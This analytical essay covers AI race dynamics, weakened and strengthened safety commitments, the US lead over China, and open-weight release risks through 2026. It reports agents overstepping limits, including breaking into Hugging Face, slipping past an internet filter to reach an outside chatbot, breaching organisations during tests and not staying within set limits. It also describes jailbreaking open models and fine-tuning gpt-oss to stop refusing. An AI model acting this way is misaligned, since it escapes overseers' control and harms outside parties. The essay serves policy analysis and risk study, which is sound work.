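DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American stock market history. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. The White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

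US policy on AI safety began to change before the panic over R1. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released the model, and in February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. R1 probably made the existing policy easier to defend, but it is hard to show that it did more than that.

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded more directly, welcoming the new competitor and writing on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but it had already promised that model for about the end of January. His post therefore shows that competition affected how OpenAI talked about its schedule, but not that OpenAI skipped any tests. Amodei told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that people were overreacting to DeepSeek, although he accepted that it was a serious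 new competitor.

### Shorter tests, late documents and a dropped pledge

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. It cited eight people familiar with the testing, some of whom blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. METR also said it had evaluated o3 that month in a relatively short time.

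OpenAI's explanation was that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. This could be true, since a program can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers expected. Later that month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. It then admitted that some expert testers had felt something was off, and that it had gone ahead because other tests and user feedback looked good. OpenAI failed to act on warnings, but there's no direct evidence that competition was the cause.

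OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025, adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

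The clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on its rivals', as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard achieves little if users can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The conditions also make it harder to use the clause as an excuse. But if every company promised only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, that company would set the standard for all of them.

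Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. In 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it assesses the risks of its models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. The delay doesn't show that Google skipped testing, but people outside the company couldn't check its claims during those weeks, when the model was already available to the public.

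xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. It had also missed its own deadline in May for a finished safety framework. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had started late and was catching up quickly, which fits the idea that followers take more risks. A small safety team or a lack of interest would explain the delay just as well.

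Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that competition weakened a commitment. In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

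That argument may be correct, but it means dropping the pledge in a close race, when it would have mattered most. A company in that position needs a firm promise to make it stop, because it would give up far more by pausing than a company with a large lead. Anthropic added other duties, including regular public reports on the risks of its models. METR has reviewed those reports and found real faults in them, so the reports are useful for outside scrutiny, but publishing them demands much less of a company than stopping.

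### Stronger safeguards and legal duties

Some safeguards became stronger in the same period. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter protection against theft of its weights and misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This was a precaution, because Anthropic had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough to require such protection. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological misuse when it released ChatGPT agent. Both companies were competing closely at the time, so competition did not stop them from adding some safeguards.

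These measures interfered little with ordinary use, since most customers never ask about pathogens, and they didn't delay either company's finished models for long. In a joint exercise published in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as helping with misuse and deceiving users. This also slowed them little, because the models were already public. The exercise gave each company a reason to find faults that the other might have missed or preferred not to publish.

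Amodei thinks that competition can improve safety, an idea he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei heads a company that benefits from its reputation for safety, and he gives no figures. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

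Law can change the incentives more reliably, because a rule that applies to every company doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. A six-week delay like that of Grok 4's model card would now be hard to reconcile with that law. But companies still write their own frameworks, so a company can include a clause about responding to rivals, act on it, and still comply.

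The American government has also intervened directly. In June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launch, when a letter from the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* says the apparent trigger was concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. The withdrawal was a serious commercial loss for Anthropic, which had the most powerful public model at the time. It is evidence that governments can override competition at short notice, but not that Anthropic would have withdrawn the model on its own.

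### The pauses of 2026

The 2026 pauses are stronger evidence about whether competition weakens safety practice than safeguards that require little sacrifice. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face while the company was testing their cyber skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

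On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

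In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI accepted that delay while its closest rivals were still developing their models, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a company in a close race can never risk stopping.

But the pauses followed visible failures, which companies had business reasons to address. Models that attack outsiders can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Companies face much less of this pressure over a danger that no one has seen yet. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. The pauses show that companies will stop after an incident, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give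 up months of work because of a risk assessment alone.

The incidents also made companies more willing to talk about slowing down together. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing. The second Fudenberg and Koh model would predict this when firms come to see the danger as greater, though agreeing in public doesn't commit a firm to anything.

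Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard compliance would be to verify.

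Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Evaluators inside a company could reduce the problem of hidden progress, since they could see unreleased models and report whether the company was keeping its promises. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because each company still gains as much from going faster, though better audits could make development at a given speed safer.

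### Whether a lead gives room to slow down

Amodei says that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed any more, Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wants democracies to make that lead as large as possible, including through tighter export controls. Trump opposes slowing down, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that "whoever wins AI wins". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that the two still agree that the US must stop China from catching up.

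The effect of a slowdown depends on whether Chinese companies slow down too. Suppose the US is six months ahead and China advances at the old American pace. If American companies work at half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. By then the US is six months behind where it would otherwise have been, a delay equal to its original lead.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China draws level | Delay gained by then |
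|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| none | 100% | 6 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 75% | 24 months | 12 months |
| none | 75% | 8 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 75% | never | no limit |

If China doesn't slow down at all, a six-month lead gives the US six extra months, whether it uses up the lead quickly or slowly. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer. A lead of about six months isn't enough for that unless it grows or Chinese progress also slows, which helps explain why his plan includes both export controls and an international agreement.

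Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would satisfy the people who call for one. Several people in Washington told her that stricter controls would increase the lead and make them more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American policy implies that the lead should always be larger.

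Qian blames this partly on fears that have little to do with the capabilities of the best models. People point to China's talent, electricity and data as signs that it will soon overtake the US. She replies that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but that doesn't make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies in both countries train largely on the same material. If people keep fearing that China is about to win despite evidence that it is behind, they can always argue against slowing down by saying the US must get ahead first.

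This is a good criticism of how people use the lead in politics. Amodei's arithmetic still holds, since a slowdown longer than the lead would let China pass if Chinese companies kept going. But the table shows that someone who takes the arithmetic seriously could name a figure. A country that wants a year's delay needs a year's lead, or good reason to think its rival will slow down too.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and other ways of following American work. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might barely change.

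Limiting the computing power that American companies spend on research would set them back more, but perhaps less than people expect. Under the formula used earlier for followers, a company with half as much computing power as an equally good rival falls only about three months behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

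Parrack's estimate starts from an overall American advantage of nine to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to one. Either would be a larger margin than a few months of better models. But Parrack acknowledges that China might pool its computing power while American companies continue to compete, or that export controls might fail. The US could also lose its lead without noticing. Better protection against theft would matter too, because a rival that steals a model's weights can erase a lead overnight.

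A lead over China also doesn't remove the pressure on American companies to compete with each other. OpenAI could be a year ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still lose customers to Anthropic or Google if it slowed down alone. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow down only partway. In November Amodei, who still rejects a complete pause, proposed American legislation that would include speed limits, which could address this problem if governments enforced it equally.

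A law that allowed a slowdown only while the lead exceeded a set number of months would need an agreed way to measure that lead. Estimates of the open-weight lag in 2026 run from three months to more than eight, and estimates for Chinese models have similar problems. Opponents of a slowdown could quote the lowest figure and supporters the highest, so how to measure the lead would become part of the political dispute.

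## What a short lag means for dangerous capabilities

Most AI timelines forecast when a capability will first exist. For a dangerous capability, it also matters when anyone will be able to use it without supervision. The company that first develops it can choose its customers and monitor how they use it, but this protects the public much less once an open-weight model has the same capability.

The simplest estimate of that date is

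date of open access = date a closed model first had the capability + lag in that field.

Take the ability to build a complete exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. UK AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber give these dates for an open-weight equivalent:

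| Lag | Basis | Date of open access |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | lowest estimate for 2026 models | August 2026 |
| 7 months | highest estimate for 2026 models | November 2026 |
| 10 months | highest estimate for 2025 models | February 2027 |

The earliest date was right. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. But in July, Kimi K3 built none in the American and British governments' tests on the same benchmark, so the later dates would have looked more likely then.

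The answer also depends on how reliable the model has to be. If Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at a simulated network attack is enough, that capability became openly available on 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights. If the model has to succeed more often than not, as the best closed models did, the capability was not yet openly available. Ten independent attempts at a 10% success rate give a 65% chance of at least one success, but on a real network each failure could alert the defenders.

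### What the date leaves out

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Holding it in memory would take 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, which rules out home computers but not rented servers. Smaller models can also be dangerous. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

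That job took only 20 minutes of human attention, but the humans were working with Anthropic, and a novice might not have known what to ask for. An attacker also has to choose a target and avoid getting caught. The simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if it already had a way in.

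Defenders can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Because fixing flaws also takes time, a modest change in the lag can make a large difference to how much defenders get done. If writing and installing a fix takes two months, for example, a four-month lag leaves two months for finding flaws and a seven-month lag leaves five.

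So far there is little public evidence of serious harm from GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model in the month or more since its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

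### Why nobody can take a release back

Keeping the weights private lets a developer ban users and repair weak safeguards after release. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 and restored access on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A developer could not do this with a model that thousands of people had already copied.

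Safeguards trained into the model don't solve this problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that users running their own copy can get around its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the government testers also found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits.

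A developer also can't know everything a released model will eventually be able to do, because other people can keep fine-tuning it and writing better software around it. In cybersecurity, the danger from an old model may fade as companies fix the flaws it can find, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go out of date so easily.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after modifying one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled team with millions of dollars to spend on computing but without the means to build a comparable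 model from scratch.

They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity, and never released the resulting models. They mainly compared these models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

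| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (OpenAI) | one point better on one test, worse on the others | usually the best, sometimes only narrowly |
| Biology (SecureBio, a non-profit) | about the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 (updated) |
| Security competitions | worse | not tested |
| Simulated networks | both scored 0% without hints | not tested |

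Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the modified versions fell short of High in both fields.

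The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give those models the same extra training. But they used small training sets and fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio's results support the same conclusion.

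### How far the result carries over to 2026

The conclusion about gpt-oss doesn't extend to the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Extra training in cybersecurity barely helped gpt-oss because it was a poor agent. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these faults, and fixing them also removes an obstacle to attacks. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, though on a different network. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which scores above o3 on the ECI.

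The method is still useful, but each new model needs its own test. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. Biology is harder to assess than cyber because there is no reliable lag for calculating the date, as UK AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities.

Comparing each model only with what is already available can also miss a gradual rise in danger. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 100 points, the best open-weight model scores 80, and developers agree not to beat the current best by more than 5. Four releases that each gain 5 points would bring the best model to 100, even though every developer kept to the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend also considering the absolute level of risk.

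Moonshot's policy for Kimi K3.1 Pro has a similar weakness. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this would let it release weights with any cyber capability a closed model already has.

Moonshot did try to limit K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities by removing cyber-related material from its training data. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the filtering. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model still beat its predecessor, and nobody has independently verified the figures. OpenAI had less success with a milder version of this approach in biology. It roughly halved some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, and the model still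 did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

### The dispute over publishing weights

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the case for open weights. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir also signed it at its launch on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend and that Anthropic had not signed.

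The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways that outsiders can't detect. Open weights let many more researchers look for faults and develop safeguards. They also let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and they keep a few providers from controlling a critical technology.

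The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports the argument about control. Users outside the US lost access for almost three weeks because of an unpublished letter from one government. That government could not have switched off a model running on the users' own computers. The argument about scrutiny is strong for research, some of which requires access to the weights, but weaker for safety after release. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, users can install a fix, but an attacker has no reason to install a safer version of a model.

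Open weights also help defenders. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview and was unlikely to pick a small hospital or town council. With an open-weight model, such organisations could check their own systems without sending private data to another company. Those with the staff to act on what they find benefit most, while an organisation that is slow to install fixes may lose more from attackers having the model than it gains from using the model itself.

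Critics mostly want limits based on what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open up a model in stages, as evidence accumulates that they can manage its risks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models, which would leave most releases unrestricted. Amodei wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models.

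The letter also calls for rigorous testing, so the two sides differ mainly on when to act. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable when a developer can then withdraw the product, but much riskier when it can't. This favours testing the few models near a dangerous level before release, but gives little reason to restrict weaker models, which also have real benefits.

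Both sides also have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices.

### American and European rules

The US government has restricted closed models more directly than open ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A rule on rented chips from that month doesn't stop anyone from publishing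 weights.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. In August the White House told companies that it would exclude open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CAISI can still test such models after release, as it did with GLM-5.3, but by then it can only warn people. In July the New York Times reported that the White House favoured bans on specific Chinese models over a blanket ban. Such bans would be much more effective against American companies than against criminals abroad.

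The European Union's AI Act covers both open and closed models. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, advises developers on how to comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and to tell later users about the risks. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* finds significant gaps in this approach, because many standard security measures stop working once the developer no longer controls the weights.

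China's rules may matter more, because most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. If officials apply the final rules to general-purpose models with strong cyber skills, companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot might have to weaken those skills before publishing the weights, or keep their best models closed.
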